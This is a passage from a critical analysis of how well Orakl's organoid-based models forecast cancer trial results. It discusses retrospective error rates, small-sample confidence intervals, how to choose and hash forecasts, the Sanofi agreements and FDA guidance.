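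Naguib and colleagues tested the model on a finished trial of 78 people with advanced small-cell lung cancer, which compared a new drug plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone. The earlier trial had 419 patients on similar chemotherapy. The researchers gave the model only the data available at three points during enrolment: 9 patients at month 4, 39 at month 11 and 71 at month 19. For chemotherapy alone, the forecasts of progression-free survival were accurate each time, within the stated uncertainty. The overall survival forecast had settled by month 11.

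For the new drug, however, the PFS forecast was too pessimistic and too confident. The researchers' main explanation is that growth rates only become visible once tumours start growing back. The fastest-growing tumours show this regrowth most clearly, so they raise the estimated average growth rate, which the model then applies to patients whose tumours are still shrinking.

Naguib and colleagues argue that it is safer for a forecast to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, because continuing with a bad drug usually costs more than stopping a good one. This is reasonable for a single-arm trial. But in a trial that compares a new drug with chemotherapy, if the forecast is too low for the new drug and about right for chemotherapy, the new drug will look worse than it is, and a company could abandon a drug that works.

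The month-4 result is also less remarkable than it sounds. With nine patients, the forecast must depend heavily on the 419 from the earlier trial, whose median PFS was 5.7 months in both arms. The paper doesn't report how accurate a simple forecast of 5.7 months would have been. The test also excluded patients who had no scan after starting treatment, so anyone who died very early would be missing.

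Altis Labs, a Toronto company that raised $25 million in September 2026, predicts survival directly from scan images (Nichols, 2026). In a retrospective Johnson & Johnson analysis of a lung cancer trial, its measure detected a treatment effect 11 months before the progression-free survival result, according to *Altis Labs raises $25 million USD Series A to expand AI* (Nichols, 2026).

### The average of earlier trials

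The simplest forecast is the average PFS in earlier trials of the same disease and line of treatment. (First-line treatment is the first given for advanced cancer, and second-line treatment follows when that stops working.) Anyone with the published results can calculate this average in an afternoon, so a more complex method should be more accurate.

Applied Clinical Trials' *A Digital Twin of RAS Wildtype Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (2026) describes a "digital twin" that is in effect such an average. The data company Phesi searched a database of about 120 million patients for people with this type of colorectal cancer who had received standard first-line treatment. It found 1,455 patients in 11 groups from published trials. The median PFS in these groups ranged from 11 to 14.6 months. Phesi's forecast was 11.9 months, the median of these figures weighted by group size.

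The article lists seven medians from other studies: 10.7 (twice), 11.2, 12.0, 12.7, 13.3 and 15.0 months. The forecast differs from them by 1.2 months on average (the mean absolute error). This is only a rough estimate, because Phesi paid for the study and the article includes only selected trials. Still, it suggests that an organoid forecast for the standard arm of a similar trial would need an error well below 1.2 months to be useful.

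The threshold would differ for other cancers. An error of 1.2 months is about 10% of the PFS in this example, but would be about a third in second-line pancreatic cancer, where patients on chemotherapy typically go three or four months without progression. A fair comparison therefore needs a separate average for each disease and line of treatment, calculated only from trials published before the one being forecast.

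An average of past trials can't identify a drug that is much better than its predecessors. Targeted Oncology's *Daraxonrasib Nearly Doubles OS vs Chemotherapy in Metastatic PDAC* (2026) reports that daraxonrasib roughly doubled median PFS compared with chemotherapy in the RASolute 302 trial. A forecast that used the chemotherapy figure for both arms would have been more than three and a half months too low for daraxonrasib. But most new cancer drugs fail, so a forecast that a drug will be no better than the old treatment is usually close. An organoid test has to identify the exceptions without predicting success for too many drugs that fail.

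### What each method can do, and when

| Forecast based on | Data needed | Earliest use for a new drug | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier trials | Published results | Before phase I | Assumes the drug is no better than existing ones |
| Records and molecular data | Records, tumour sequencing and outcomes from many patients | Before phase I, but only with laboratory data on the drug | Contains little about a drug no patient has taken |
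| Early scans | Repeated scans from the trial, and data from an earlier one | A few months into the trial | Cannot help decide whether to start that trial |
| Organoids | Living tumour tissue, drug tests and matching patient records | Before phase I | Leaves out much of the body |

Naguib and colleagues describe earlier work that used tumour measurements from phase II scans to predict survival in phase III, with some success in colorectal and lung cancer. A company deciding whether to pay for a phase III trial may therefore already have useful scans. An organoid forecast adds less at that point and is most clearly useful earlier, before anyone has taken the drug.

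Even then, the advantage depends on how the drug works. Quemliclustat blocks an enzyme that helps produce adenosine, a molecule that suppresses immune cells, so it would probably show little effect in organoids made only of cancer cells. Organoids are better suited to testing a drug like daraxonrasib, which acts on a protein inside cancer cells.

A forecaster could also combine the methods. An organoid forecast could replace the average of earlier trials as the starting assumption for a model like PIONEER, which would then revise it as scans arrived. The organoid forecast would matter most in the first few months, when the model has data from only a few patients and depends mostly on its starting assumption.

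## How well the forecasts matched real trials

Orakl's main evidence about whole trials is an April 2026 preprint that compares the model's forecasts with the results of 23 finished trials in colorectal and pancreatic cancer. Stanciuc reports that the forecasts of progression-free survival were off by 0.82 months on average. The forecasts were right about which treatment was better in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the trials involved standard chemotherapy, and Orakl made all the forecasts after the results had come out.

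### An average error of 0.82 months

An error of 0.82 months is about 25 days, less than half the eight weeks that often pass between two scans. The same error matters more in trials where PFS is short. It is about 7% of the 11.9-month PFS that Phesi calculated for first-line treatment of one type of colorectal cancer, but 23% of the 3.6-month PFS of patients on chemotherapy in the pancreatic cancer trial RASolute 302. Press accounts of the preprint give a single average for both cancers, so the model could be very accurate for one and poor for the other.

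The average is also uncertain because it comes from only 23 trials. If there was one forecast per trial and the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.6 to 1.1 months.

Part of any error is down to chance, especially in small arms. If the true median is six months and the hazard is constant, a forecaster who knew it would still miss the published median:

| Patients in the arm | Average error of a perfect forecast |
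|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 months |
| 70 | 0.8 months |
| 100 | 0.7 months |
| 250 | 0.4 months |

The press accounts don't give the size of the trial arms in Orakl's test, which makes a big difference to how impressive the average error of 0.82 months is. If the typical arm had about 70 patients, that error would be close to the best anyone could do, but if it had 250, most of the error would come from the model. An average error far below the error expected from chance would be a bad sign, because it would suggest that the model had already learned from the results it was forecasting.

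They also don't mention a comparison with the average of earlier trials. Phesi's average was off by 1.2 months, which is worse than 0.82, but it covered only first-line colorectal cancer, where PFS is long and varies a lot. In second-line pancreatic cancer, a forecast of 3.5 months for every chemotherapy arm would usually be off by half a month or less. Whether 0.82 months beats the simple average depends on how many trials of each kind were among the 23. Orakl could check this by calculating the errors of its forecasts and of the simple average on the same trials.

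### Seven right out of eight

Seven correct out of eight is 87.5%, but eight comparisons are too few to estimate accuracy precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 99.7%, so the result is consistent with a model that is almost always right or with one that does no better than chance. Flipping a coin would get at least seven of the eight right 3.5% of the time.

Even without organoid data, though, a cancer doctor could probably do better than a coin flip by always picking the arm with more drugs, or the experimental arm. If a rule like that were right three times out of four, it would have a 37% chance of getting at least seven out of eight right. The preprint's result is therefore some evidence that the model does better than chance, but hardly any evidence that it does better than an informed guess.

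A ninth comparison would have moved the score to 89% if correct or 78% if wrong. With 35 of 40 comparisons correct, the confidence interval would narrow to between 73% and 96%. That would rule out the possibility that the forecasts were no better than a coin toss, and nearly rule out the possibility that they were no better than the doctor's rule.

It also isn't clear from the press accounts why 23 trials produced only eight comparisons. Some trials may have had a single arm, or Orakl may not have tested the drugs from both arms on its organoids. It may also have left out trials in which the two arms did about equally well. That would be defensible, because a near-tie has no meaningful winner. If the true medians are 6.0 and 6.5 months and each arm has 150 patients, the observed medians will be in the wrong order about three times in ten, and a correct forecast will be scored as wrong. But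 dropping near-ties raises the score, so a modeller has to set the cutoff before looking at the forecasts.

### How errors in two arms affect the choice between them

Drugmakers usually care less about the exact median in each arm than about which arm does better. The average error gives a rough idea of how often the model would get that comparison wrong.

If the forecast errors are normally distributed and unbiased, their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. An average of 0.82 months then implies a standard deviation of about 1.03 months in each arm. If the errors in the two arms are also unrelated, the error in the forecast gap between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 1.45 months. The model picks the wrong arm when this error is larger than the true gap and in the opposite direction.

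The first column of percentages below applies if the forecast errors for the two arms are unrelated. The other two columns apply if the errors are correlated, so that when the forecast for one arm is too high, the other tends to be too high too.

| Actual gap in median PFS | Wrong arm, unrelated errors | Wrong arm, correlation of 0.5 | Wrong arm, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 37% | 31% | 22% |
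| 1.0 months | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| 1.7 months | 12% | 5% | Under 1% |

Errors that affect both arms equally matter less because they cancel when the forecaster subtracts one arm from the other. Suppose the model forecasts 6.0 months for one treatment and 7.7 for the other, but the trial enrols sicker patients than expected and the results are 5.0 and 6.7. Both forecasts are one month too high, but the forecast gap of 1.7 months is correct. Scanning patients more often than the model assumed would have a similar effect.

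Errors specific to one drug don't cancel out when a trial's arms are compared. If the laboratory tests one drug at ten times the concentration that patients' blood can reach, only the forecast for that drug's arm will be too optimistic. Chance variation in a small arm also affects only that arm.

With an average error of 0.82 months, one would expect about seven correct picks out of eight if the typical gap between arms was around 1.7 months, or if the gaps were smaller and the errors for the two arms tended to go in the same direction. Shared errors are quite likely when a trial compares one chemotherapy with another, because the model was trained on the same kinds of patients for both. They are less likely when a trial compares a new drug with chemotherapy, because the model has less relevant data on the new drug. Its error for that drug will probably also be larger than 0.82 months. A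 score from chemotherapy trials therefore probably overstates how often the model would pick correctly for clients testing new drugs, who need it most.

The table also doesn't account for bias in the model. If the model overrated every new drug by a month, and the new drug was really half a month worse than chemotherapy, the model would pick the new drug 63% of the time, with the table's other assumptions unchanged. The preprint's average can't reveal such a bias because a mean absolute error treats overestimates and underestimates the same. To check for one, Orakl would need to publish the average signed error separately for new and old drugs.

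### Why finished trials are easier to forecast

A retrospective test is a sensible place to start because it costs little and doesn't require years of waiting. But a modeller who can see the trial results can make the forecasts look better than they are in several ways, most of them unintentional.

The choice of trials can make a model look more accurate than it is. Leaving out the 20% of forecasts with the largest errors lowers the average error by about 30%, so a model with an average error of 1.17 months would appear to be off by 0.82 months. Researchers can have honest reasons to leave out a trial, such as when the laboratory never tested the drug. Writing down the selection rule before the test guards against biased choices. The rule might include every phase III trial in metastatic pancreatic cancer since a certain year whose drugs are in the laboratory's panel. None of the press accounts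 reports how Orakl chose its 23 trials.

Orakl may also have used the trials it forecast to build its model. This would be a serious problem if it used them to set the cut-off for a sensitive organoid or the link between cell death and PFS. Learning about chemotherapy from other patients and other trials would be fine. Statisticians usually separate the data used for fitting and testing by leaving out one trial, fitting the model to the rest, forecasting the omitted trial, and repeating this for every trial. It is unclear from the press accounts whether Orakl did something similar.

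Repeated adjustment can have the same effect. A team that gets five out of eight on its first attempt will naturally look for what went wrong and try again. If it tried 20 unrelated versions of a model, each no better than a coin toss, there would be a 51% chance of at least one getting seven or more right. Real versions of a model resemble each other, which lowers the chance, but readers can still learn little from a final score unless they know how many attempts came before it.

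When a trial has already finished, the forecaster also knows who enrolled. Even an honest retrospective test therefore measures how well the model works with better information than a client will have.

Hiding the results from the modellers removes some of these problems. *Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”* describes a drug safety study in which researchers tested 27 drugs on a liver-on-a-chip, a small device containing living liver cells, without knowing which drugs were toxic. The device identified 87% of the toxic drugs and raised no false alarms. An industry consortium had chosen the reference set of drugs, so the researchers could not pick ones that suited their device. The review recommends that developers also specify in advance which decision a test will support, what they will compare it with, and which errors they can accept.

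Individual patients' results are easier to hide from forecasters than the results of whole trials, because anyone who works on pancreatic cancer already knows how the major trials turned out. Orakl's competitor Concr predicted outcomes for patients in a randomised pancreatic cancer trial without seeing how they fared, and researchers in Toronto then scored the predictions, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *Independent test shows Concr’s 'digital twins' predict whether chemotherapy will control* (2026). This is a stronger design than a company scoring itself, but it tests predictions about patients, not about which arm of a trial will do better.

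### Where the 90% comes from

The figure in most of the publicity is 90% accuracy, rather than the 0.82 months or the seven out of eight. Accounts differ on what it measures. Stanciuc attributes it to Norrsken and describes it only as the system's accuracy. Pennic describes it as accuracy in predicting the outcomes of cancer trials. *AI Cancer Models Face Validation Challenge* (Yesil, 2026), a short article by a doctor who writes about medical AI, describes it as accuracy in predicting drug responses, which could mean the responses of individual patients.

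European Biotechnology had already reported the figure in its article on Orakl's agreements with Sanofi, as an accuracy of "up to 90%" attributed to the preprint. The "up to" suggests that 90% was the best of several results, perhaps for one cancer or one measure. Yesil also attributes the figure to retrospective data in the preprint, but neither article gives the calculation.

It is tempting to assume that the 90% is the seven out of eight rounded up, or the AUROC of 0.903 from Orakl's 2024 abstract. Neither fits well. Seven out of eight would normally round to 88%, and the AUROC is older than the preprint and concerns patients instead of trials. Without a definition, the 90% could be any of several quite different things:

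| What the 90% might mean | How a simple method could score |
|---|---|
| Share of comparisons in which the model picks the better arm | 50% by flipping a coin, more with an informed rule |
| Share of trials whose success or failure the model predicts | About 64% by always predicting failure, if cancer trials resemble the average |
| 100% minus the average error as a share of PFS | About 90% for Phesi's average of past trials |
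| Correlation between forecast and actual PFS | Above 0.9 by knowing only the cancer and line of treatment |

The last two rows show that 90% accuracy might mean little. Phesi's forecast was a single number that took no account of the drug. It was off by 1.2 months in trials where PFS averaged about 12 months, so it was 90% accurate by the third definition.

A test that mixes very different trials can easily produce a high correlation. For example, four equally common kinds of trial might have typical progression-free survival of 3, 6, 6 and 11 months, with individual results varying around those figures by a standard deviation of 1.2 months. A forecaster who always gave the typical figure for each kind of trial would achieve a correlation of about 0.92 without being able to tell one drug from another.

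The first definition would be the most useful to a drugmaker, and 90% would be a very good score on it if it were based on enough comparisons. But if the figure comes from the preprint, it is based on at most the 23 trials, which mainly test how well the model handles chemotherapy.

### The forecasts of recent pancreatic trials

Pennic also reports that Orakl has made prospective predictions that "closely anticipated recent pancreatic cancer trial results". Such predictions would be much better evidence than the preprint, because nobody can choose trials or adjust a model to fit results that don't exist yet. But the article doesn't name the trials, define "closely", give the forecasts or their dates, or mention where Orakl published them.

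In its 2024 abstract, Orakl used "prospective" for predictions about treatments that patients received after the laboratory had established their organoids. That order of events makes a study more realistic, but it doesn't mean that anyone wrote down the prediction before the outcome was known. A trial forecast is prospective only if the forecaster finalized it before the result came out.

Orakl's scientists have worked on pancreatic trials for some time. One of their abstracts for the American Society of Clinical Oncology is *Cohort-level patient-derived organoid assays and prediction of clinical trial outcomes in PDAC*, by Ronteix, Bouteiller and colleagues (PDAC is the most common type of pancreatic cancer). The reference list of *ScreenShot* dates it to 2025. Five of its nine authors work for Orakl or own shares in it. The title could describe forecasts of past or future trials, so it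 doesn't show whether Orakl made any forecasts before the results were known.

The most prominent recent pancreatic cancer result was from RASolute 302. Researchers presented it at the society's annual meeting in Chicago, which ran from 29 May to 2 June 2026, according to Let's Win's *ASCO 2026* (2026). A prospective forecast of that trial would have to predate the meeting and any earlier announcement of the result. Pennic doesn't report whether Orakl made one. Daraxonrasib doubled median progression-free survival in the trial, the kind of effect that a forecaster of new drugs must be able to predict.

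Orakl could make its prospective forecasts easy to check without revealing a client's secrets. It could write each forecast in a file, with a median and a range for each arm, and publish a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. After the trial, Orakl would release the file, and anyone could recalculate the hash to confirm that the forecast had not changed.

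The company would also have to publish every forecast, including the bad ones, because readers can't judge whether two good forecasts are impressive without knowing how many it made. If it made ten forecasts and each had a one in three chance of landing close to the result by luck, there would be a 90% chance that at least two did, and the company could publicize only those.

Even a complete list of forecasts would take time to become convincing, since coin-flipping would get three out of three right one time in eight. The forecasts should also be compared with those of people who had the same information. A drug has usually produced phase II results by the time its phase III trial begins, and an analyst could use those to make a decent guess without growing cells in a lab.

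### A precedent from cystic fibrosis

Researchers have used organoids to anticipate the failure of ataluren, a drug for cystic fibrosis. In this disease, CFTR, a protein that moves chloride across the surface of cells, doesn't work properly. About 10% of patients have a mutation that puts a stop signal partway through the CFTR gene, so their cells produce a shortened, useless protein. Ataluren is designed to make cells skip the false stop signal and produce the whole protein, according to *Targeted therapies to improve CFTR function in cystic fibrosis*.

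Zomer-van Ommen, Vijftigschild and colleagues (2016), in *Limited premature termination codon suppression by read-through agents in cystic fibrosis*, tested ataluren on gut organoids grown from patients with several of these mutations. They could not confirm that it restored any CFTR function. They also tested G418, an antibiotic that makes cells skip stop signals, and found that it restored a little. The G418 result makes the ataluren result much more convincing because it shows that the test could detect even a small effect.

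*Integration of biological avatars* counts this as a case in which organoids predicted ataluren's failure before the phase III result. The prediction did come before the result of a later phase III trial, but an earlier one had already missed its main goal in 2014. A sceptic could have predicted another failure without organoids. Zomer-van Ommen and colleagues concluded that patients needed better drugs of this type, which implies that ataluren would disappoint, but they were studying how the drug worked, not forecasting a particular trial. This is also a single case, and reviewers are more likely to remember a correct prediction than a wrong one.

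The design was still better in one respect than most tests of cancer organoids, because researchers also ran the same test on a drug known to have the desired effect. Such controls can expose flaws like the one in earlier laboratory evidence for ataluren. Researchers had measured ataluren's effect with a light-producing enzyme from fireflies, and later work found that the drug acted on the enzyme itself, which could have made ataluren look active when it was not.

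Cystic fibrosis is also an easier disease for this kind of prediction. Ataluren could help patients only by restoring CFTR, and the organoid test measured CFTR directly, so a negative result was strong evidence that the drug would fail. A cancer drug that kills organoids still has to reach the tumour at a tolerable dose and keep working for months before it can improve PFS. Organoids made only of cancer cells should therefore predict the failure of a drug like chemotherapy more reliably than its success.

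## Using a forecast to decide what to do with a drug

A drugmaker that acts on a wrong forecast either pays for a trial of a drug that fails (a false positive) or gives up a drug that would have worked (a false negative). Which mistake costs more depends on the decision the company is making.

### Whether to start a trial

Take a hypothetical forecast with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It is favourable for 90% of the drugs that would succeed and unfavourable for 90% of those that would fail. (Orakl has not published these two figures for its trial forecasts, and Norrsken's 90% may measure something else.)

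If 5% of drugs entering phase I would eventually succeed, 50 out of 1,000 are good drugs, and 45 of them get a favourable forecast. So do 95 of the 950 bad ones. A favourable forecast is therefore right in 45 cases out of 140, or 32%. An unfavourable one is right in 855 cases out of 860, or 99%. As with the organoid test, the balance changes with the base rate:

| Share of drugs that would succeed | Favourable forecasts that are right | Unfavourable forecasts that are right |
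|---|---|---|
| 5% (roughly, entering phase I) | 32% | 99% |
| 35.5% (entering phase III, according to Statista) | 83% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

Before phase I, a favourable forecast can justify running a small trial but is a poor reason to build a factory, because two thirds of the drugs with favourable forecasts will still fail. The forecasts are useful mainly for cutting the list from 1,000 drugs to 140 while keeping 45 of the 50 that would succeed.

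Whether that is worth losing five good drugs depends on the money involved. The next table uses invented figures and leaves out the company's spending on drugs that fail in later phases.

| | Before phase I | Before phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the trial | $10 million | $150 million |
| Value of a drug that succeeds, before paying for this trial | $400 million | $600 million |
| Average profit per drug if the company tests every drug | $10 million | $63 million |
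| Average profit per drug if it tests only those with a favourable forecast | $17 million | $134 million |

The forecast raises profits at both stages, and by much more before phase III because the trials it avoids there are more expensive. At both stages, a false negative costs more than a false positive. Missing a good drug before phase I loses $390 million, 39 times the cost of a wasted trial, while before phase III the ratio is three to one. An early forecast with the same specificity therefore has to catch at least about 56% of the good drugs, or the company would do better to ignore it and test everything.

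All this assumes the company can afford every trial. Naguib and colleagues take the opposite view, which is more likely to be true for a company with more promising drugs than it can pay to test, because a wasted trial then replaces a trial of a better drug.

The phase III column is also optimistic in one respect, because the forecast has to pick out failures among drugs that already looked good in patients in phase II. Many of these failures shrink tumours but don't keep them from growing back, so they would probably kill organoids too. If specificity fell to 65% in this harder group, a favourable forecast would be right 59% of the time instead of 83%.

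### Choosing the cancer, the patients and the partner drug

A company with a new drug often has several cancers to choose from. Testing the drug on organoids from each is much cheaper than running a trial in each, but the more cancers the company tests, the more likely it is to get a false positive. If the drug works in none of eight cancers and the specificity is 90%, there is a 57% chance of at least one favourable forecast. A false positive is usually worse than a false negative, since a company may abandon a drug after its first trial fails, even if the drug would have worked in another cancer. A small early trial that enrols people with several types of cancer is a sensible precaution.

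The company can define the patient group too broadly or too narrowly. The drug from the opening section, which halves the rate of progression in one patient out of five, needs about 2,800 events in a trial open to all patients and 65 in a trial that selects patients with a perfect biomarker. A biomarker with 90% sensitivity and specificity would select 26% of patients, of whom 69% would benefit. The hazard ratio in that group would start at about 0.65, so a trial would need about 175 events.

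Even an imperfect biomarker can therefore keep the trial from failing. However, it excludes a tenth of the patients who would have benefited, and they may not be able to get the drug after approval either. Defining the group too broadly is the worse error when a drug helps only a minority, because a failed trial leaves everyone without the drug. But if a drug helps nearly everyone a little, a narrow definition only slows recruitment and shrinks the market.

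With combinations, a false positive is the greater worry, because adding a useless second drug exposes patients to more side effects. Drugmakers can avoid relying on a forecast by testing the drug both alone and in combination. Oncology Learning Network's *First-line daraxonrasib shows early activity in RAS-mutated metastatic pancreatic cancer* (2026) describes plans for RASolute 303, a three-arm phase III trial that will test daraxonrasib with and without chemotherapy as a first treatment. If each arm of such a trial had 250 patients, a forecast good enough to rule out one version would save 250 people from taking the worse treatment. The forecast would have to be very accurate, because a company that dropped the better version might never find out.

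### Shelved drugs and the Sanofi agreements

Companies stop developing drugs for many reasons. *Integration of biological avatars* cites an analysis of 174 phase II or III failures with a known cause, of which 132 (76%) were due to poor efficacy or safety concerns. The other 42 failed for different reasons, so a few of those drugs may work. Others may have failed because the company tested them in the wrong patients.

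A buyer who could identify these drugs might get them cheaply. A false positive costs the buyer far more than a false negative. Buying a bad drug means paying for the rights and then for a trial, while passing over a good one costs nothing up front, and there are others for sale. Owners also know more about their drugs than buyers do, and have more reason to sell the ones they have lost faith in.

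Orakl said in 2024 that it wanted to use its platform this way. In July 2026 it signed two agreements with the French drugmaker Sanofi that gave Orakl exclusive rights to four cancer drugs, according to European Biotechnology. Orakl did not disclose the drugs' targets, types, intended cancers or stage of development, the financial terms, or exactly what the rights cover. Stanciuc describes them more modestly as rights "to test" the drugs, which could mean anything from permission to run laboratory experiments to a full licence to develop and sell them. Neither article quotes Sanofi or Orakl on the agreements.

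The deal doesn't prove that Sanofi trusts Orakl's forecasts. Orakl received rights to Sanofi's drugs, and neither account mentions Sanofi paying for predictions. Sanofi may have had drugs to spare. According to Citeline's *Tech Transfer Roundup*, Sanofi has been moving investment from cancer to immunology and inflammation, although it still looks for early-stage cancer drugs.

The agreements test the method in a way that the 23 finished trials could not, because nobody knows yet how these four drugs will do. How much a success would prove depends on the drugs' stage of development, which is undisclosed. If they are about to enter phase I and each has the usual 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 19%. If Orakl picked them with a forecast as good as the hypothetical one above, that chance rises to 79%, so even one approval would be fairly strong evidence. But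 if all four are ready for phase III, the chance of at least one approval is 83% even with no forecasting skill.

How Orakl chose the four drugs also matters. If its scientists tested 30 of Sanofi's drugs and took the best four, the trial results will help show how good its forecasts are. If Sanofi offered only these four, the results will mostly show how good Sanofi's drugs are, unless Orakl publishes a forecast for each drug before its trial.

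### What Orakl's investors say about its customers

Stanciuc reports Norrsken's claim that 18 of the world's 20 biggest drugmakers are in talks with Orakl. Pennic writes that the company has a "commercial pipeline" spanning 18 of the top 20 and is turning first contacts into collaborations lasting several years. A commercial pipeline is a list of possible sales, so the two accounts are compatible, but neither means that Orakl has 18 signed contracts or gives the number of paying customers.

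The phrase is easy to misread because "pipeline" can also mean the drugs a company is developing. The search-engine description of Pennic's article refers to "18 of the top 20 pharma pipelines", which sounds as if Orakl were about to forecast trials at all 18 companies.

Large drugmakers routinely talk to young companies with new methods, and talking requires little commitment. A client that bought a second forecast after seeing how the first turned out would be much better evidence, but Orakl has been selling its products for only about a year, and few trials finish that quickly.

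### Moving into lung and gastric cancer

For each new type of cancer, Orakl needs a new set of tumours with matching patient records. In the company's 2024 study, 56 of 155 organoids had a usable record of the patient's response. If that share holds and six in ten tumours grow into organoids, Orakl would need about 230 tumours to get 50 matched patients for each treatment it wants to model.

Of the two, gastric cancer is closer to what Orakl already does. Zhao and colleagues describe a study by Vlachogiannis and others of organoids from metastatic cancers of the digestive system. In that study, 88% of the results that predicted a response to a drug were right, as were all of those that predicted resistance. Zhou and colleagues list a trial that uses organoids to choose drugs for people with metastatic pancreatic or gastric cancer. Orakl's laboratory can grow organoids from ascites, fluid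 that collects in the abdomen, as well as from biopsies, so some patients could avoid a biopsy.

Immunotherapy is harder to account for. Many people with advanced lung or gastric cancer now receive a checkpoint inhibitor as part of their first treatment, often with chemotherapy, and organoids without immune cells can't show its effect. As a result, a forecast can favor the wrong arm of a trial. In an invented example, median progression-free survival is five months on chemotherapy alone, and adding a checkpoint inhibitor gives a hazard ratio of 0.6, which raises the median to about 8.3 months. A model based only on organoid results would forecast five months for the standard arm. If it forecast seven months for a new drug, it would predict that the drug would beat the standard treatment, when the standard treatment would actually do better.

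Orakl could avoid that error by taking the standard arm's PFS from published trials. This doesn't help when the new drug is given with immunotherapy, as many are, because the drug may strengthen or weaken the immune response. For those trials, the company needs co-cultures with immune cells, and data from patients treated with immunotherapy to check the co-cultures against.

Orakl could collect such patients quickly by studying immunotherapy given before surgery. Zhao and colleagues suggest using organoids to predict whether this treatment will leave any living cancer in the tissue that the surgeon removes. That result is available within months, while PFS in people who do well on immunotherapy can take years to measure. But it is a different outcome, measured in patients with earlier disease, so Orakl would have to show that its findings also apply to advanced cancer.

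Lung cancers driven by a single mutation, such as one in the growth-signal gene EGFR, would be easier to start with because the usual drugs for them act directly on the cancer cells, as chemotherapy does. Zhou and colleagues list four registered studies of lung organoids. Three compare organoids with patients' responses or look for other links between organoids and patients, and the fourth uses organoids to choose treatment for people whose lung cancer has come back and resists drugs.

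### What the FDA accepts in place of animal tests

Before testing a new drug in people, a drugmaker must give regulators laboratory evidence that the drug is reasonably safe. In the United States, this evidence has traditionally come from animal studies. On 21 September 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule clarifying that companies can use other methods where appropriate, including human cells, organs-on-chips and computer models. The rule replaces terms such as "animal studies" with "nonclinical studies" throughout the agency's regulations. It does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence. The agency also opened a database of 25 examples of non-animal methods from its published reviews.

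The rule brings the regulations into line with a law that Congress passed in 2022. The FDA had already explained how it would judge the new methods in its March draft guidance, *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026). Developers should define the exact decision that a test will support, explain why the test is relevant to human biology, show how well it performs technically, and show that it suits its purpose. The FDA may consider a test without formal validation, but it weighs the result alongside everything else known about the drug.

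*FDA oncology draft guidance aims to reduce animal testing* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a second draft guidance, which covers cancer drugs and mainly concerns three-month toxicity studies. In some cases the FDA would accept tests in rodents alone, or an assessment of the existing evidence in place of a study in monkeys. That evidence could include results from the newer methods.

None of this helps a company that forecasts whether cancer drugs will work very much. The policy is about safety, and the March draft explicitly excludes the use of these methods in drug discovery. Its example of a good test for liver damage is a model containing several types of liver cell. Orakl's organoids contain tumour cells, so they can't replace the animal studies that look for harm to healthy organs. They could support the section of an application that describes how a drug acts, and perhaps the choice of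 dose.

Drugmakers don't need the FDA's permission to use a forecast when deciding which drugs to develop, but they still have to run trials to get a drug approved, however good the forecast is.

### A fair test of the forecasts

Howe argues in *Integration of biological avatars* that a model should be judged by whether it is fit for a particular decision, in a defined group of patients and within a set time. For Orakl, a natural choice would be the decision whether to start a phase III trial in metastatic colorectal or pancreatic cancer. The company, or preferably someone independent, would list every such trial due to report over the next few years. Orakl would then forecast all of them, including those it expected to find difficult.

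Each forecast would give the median PFS and response rate for every arm, with a range for each, and the probability that the new treatment does better. Orakl would publish a hash of the file so that any later change could be detected. It has to do this before the first public result, which often comes well before the full one. CancerNetwork reported the main findings of RASolute 302 on 13 April 2026, more than six weeks before researchers presented the trial in Chicago. A forecast dated early May would have looked prospective to anyone who went by the date of the meeting, even though the main findings were already public.

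Once a trial's results were out, Orakl would release its forecast, whether right or wrong. Other people would score it against benchmarks they had sealed at the same time as the forecast: the average of earlier trials, Orakl's own model without the organoid results, and the judgement of an analyst who had read the phase II data.

RASolute 302 can illustrate the scoring. Median PFS was 7.2 months on daraxonrasib and 3.6 on chemotherapy. CancerWorld's *When RAS becomes treatable* gives response rates of 31.6% and 11.2%. A hypothetical forecast of 5.5 months PFS for daraxonrasib and 3.8 for chemotherapy would have had an average error of 0.95 months. A benchmark of 3.5 months for both arms would have had an average error of 1.9 months, so the forecast would have halved the error despite being 1.7 months too low for daraxonrasib.

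The Brier score, a standard way to score forecast probabilities, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives a drug an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it wins and 0.64 if it loses. If 35.5% of new treatments won, a forecaster who gave each one a 35.5% chance would score 0.23. The hypothetical forecast with 90% sensitivity and specificity would score about 0.09. Unlike a count of correct picks, the Brier score penalises confident errors more than hesitant ones.

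The test would need about 45 trials to show reliably that a model that is right 90% of the time beats a simple rule that is right 75% of the time. Collecting that many trials in two cancers would probably take several years. Errors in predicted median PFS would give an earlier indication, because they can be measured for every trial arm.

Cancelled trials are a further difficulty, because if a drugmaker drops a drug after an unfavourable forecast, nobody learns whether the forecast was right, and the remaining sample contains mostly favourable forecasts. The best trials to include are therefore those that will go ahead whatever Orakl predicts, run by companies that haven't seen its forecast. RASolute 303 would be a good candidate. *Multi-modal AI modeling to predict clinical trial outcomes* (Robert de Massy, Caron and colleagues) has already applied Orakl's approach to drugs of the same type,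 and the trial's three arms would test forecasts for both a new drug and a combination.

Accurate forecasts can still be useless if they only match what drugmakers already believed. To measure usefulness, a client's development team could write down what it would do with each drug before and after seeing the forecast. The client could then count how many of the changed decisions turned out to be right. It would also have to run small trials of a few randomly chosen drugs that the team had dropped because of the forecast, to find out how many good drugs it was losing.
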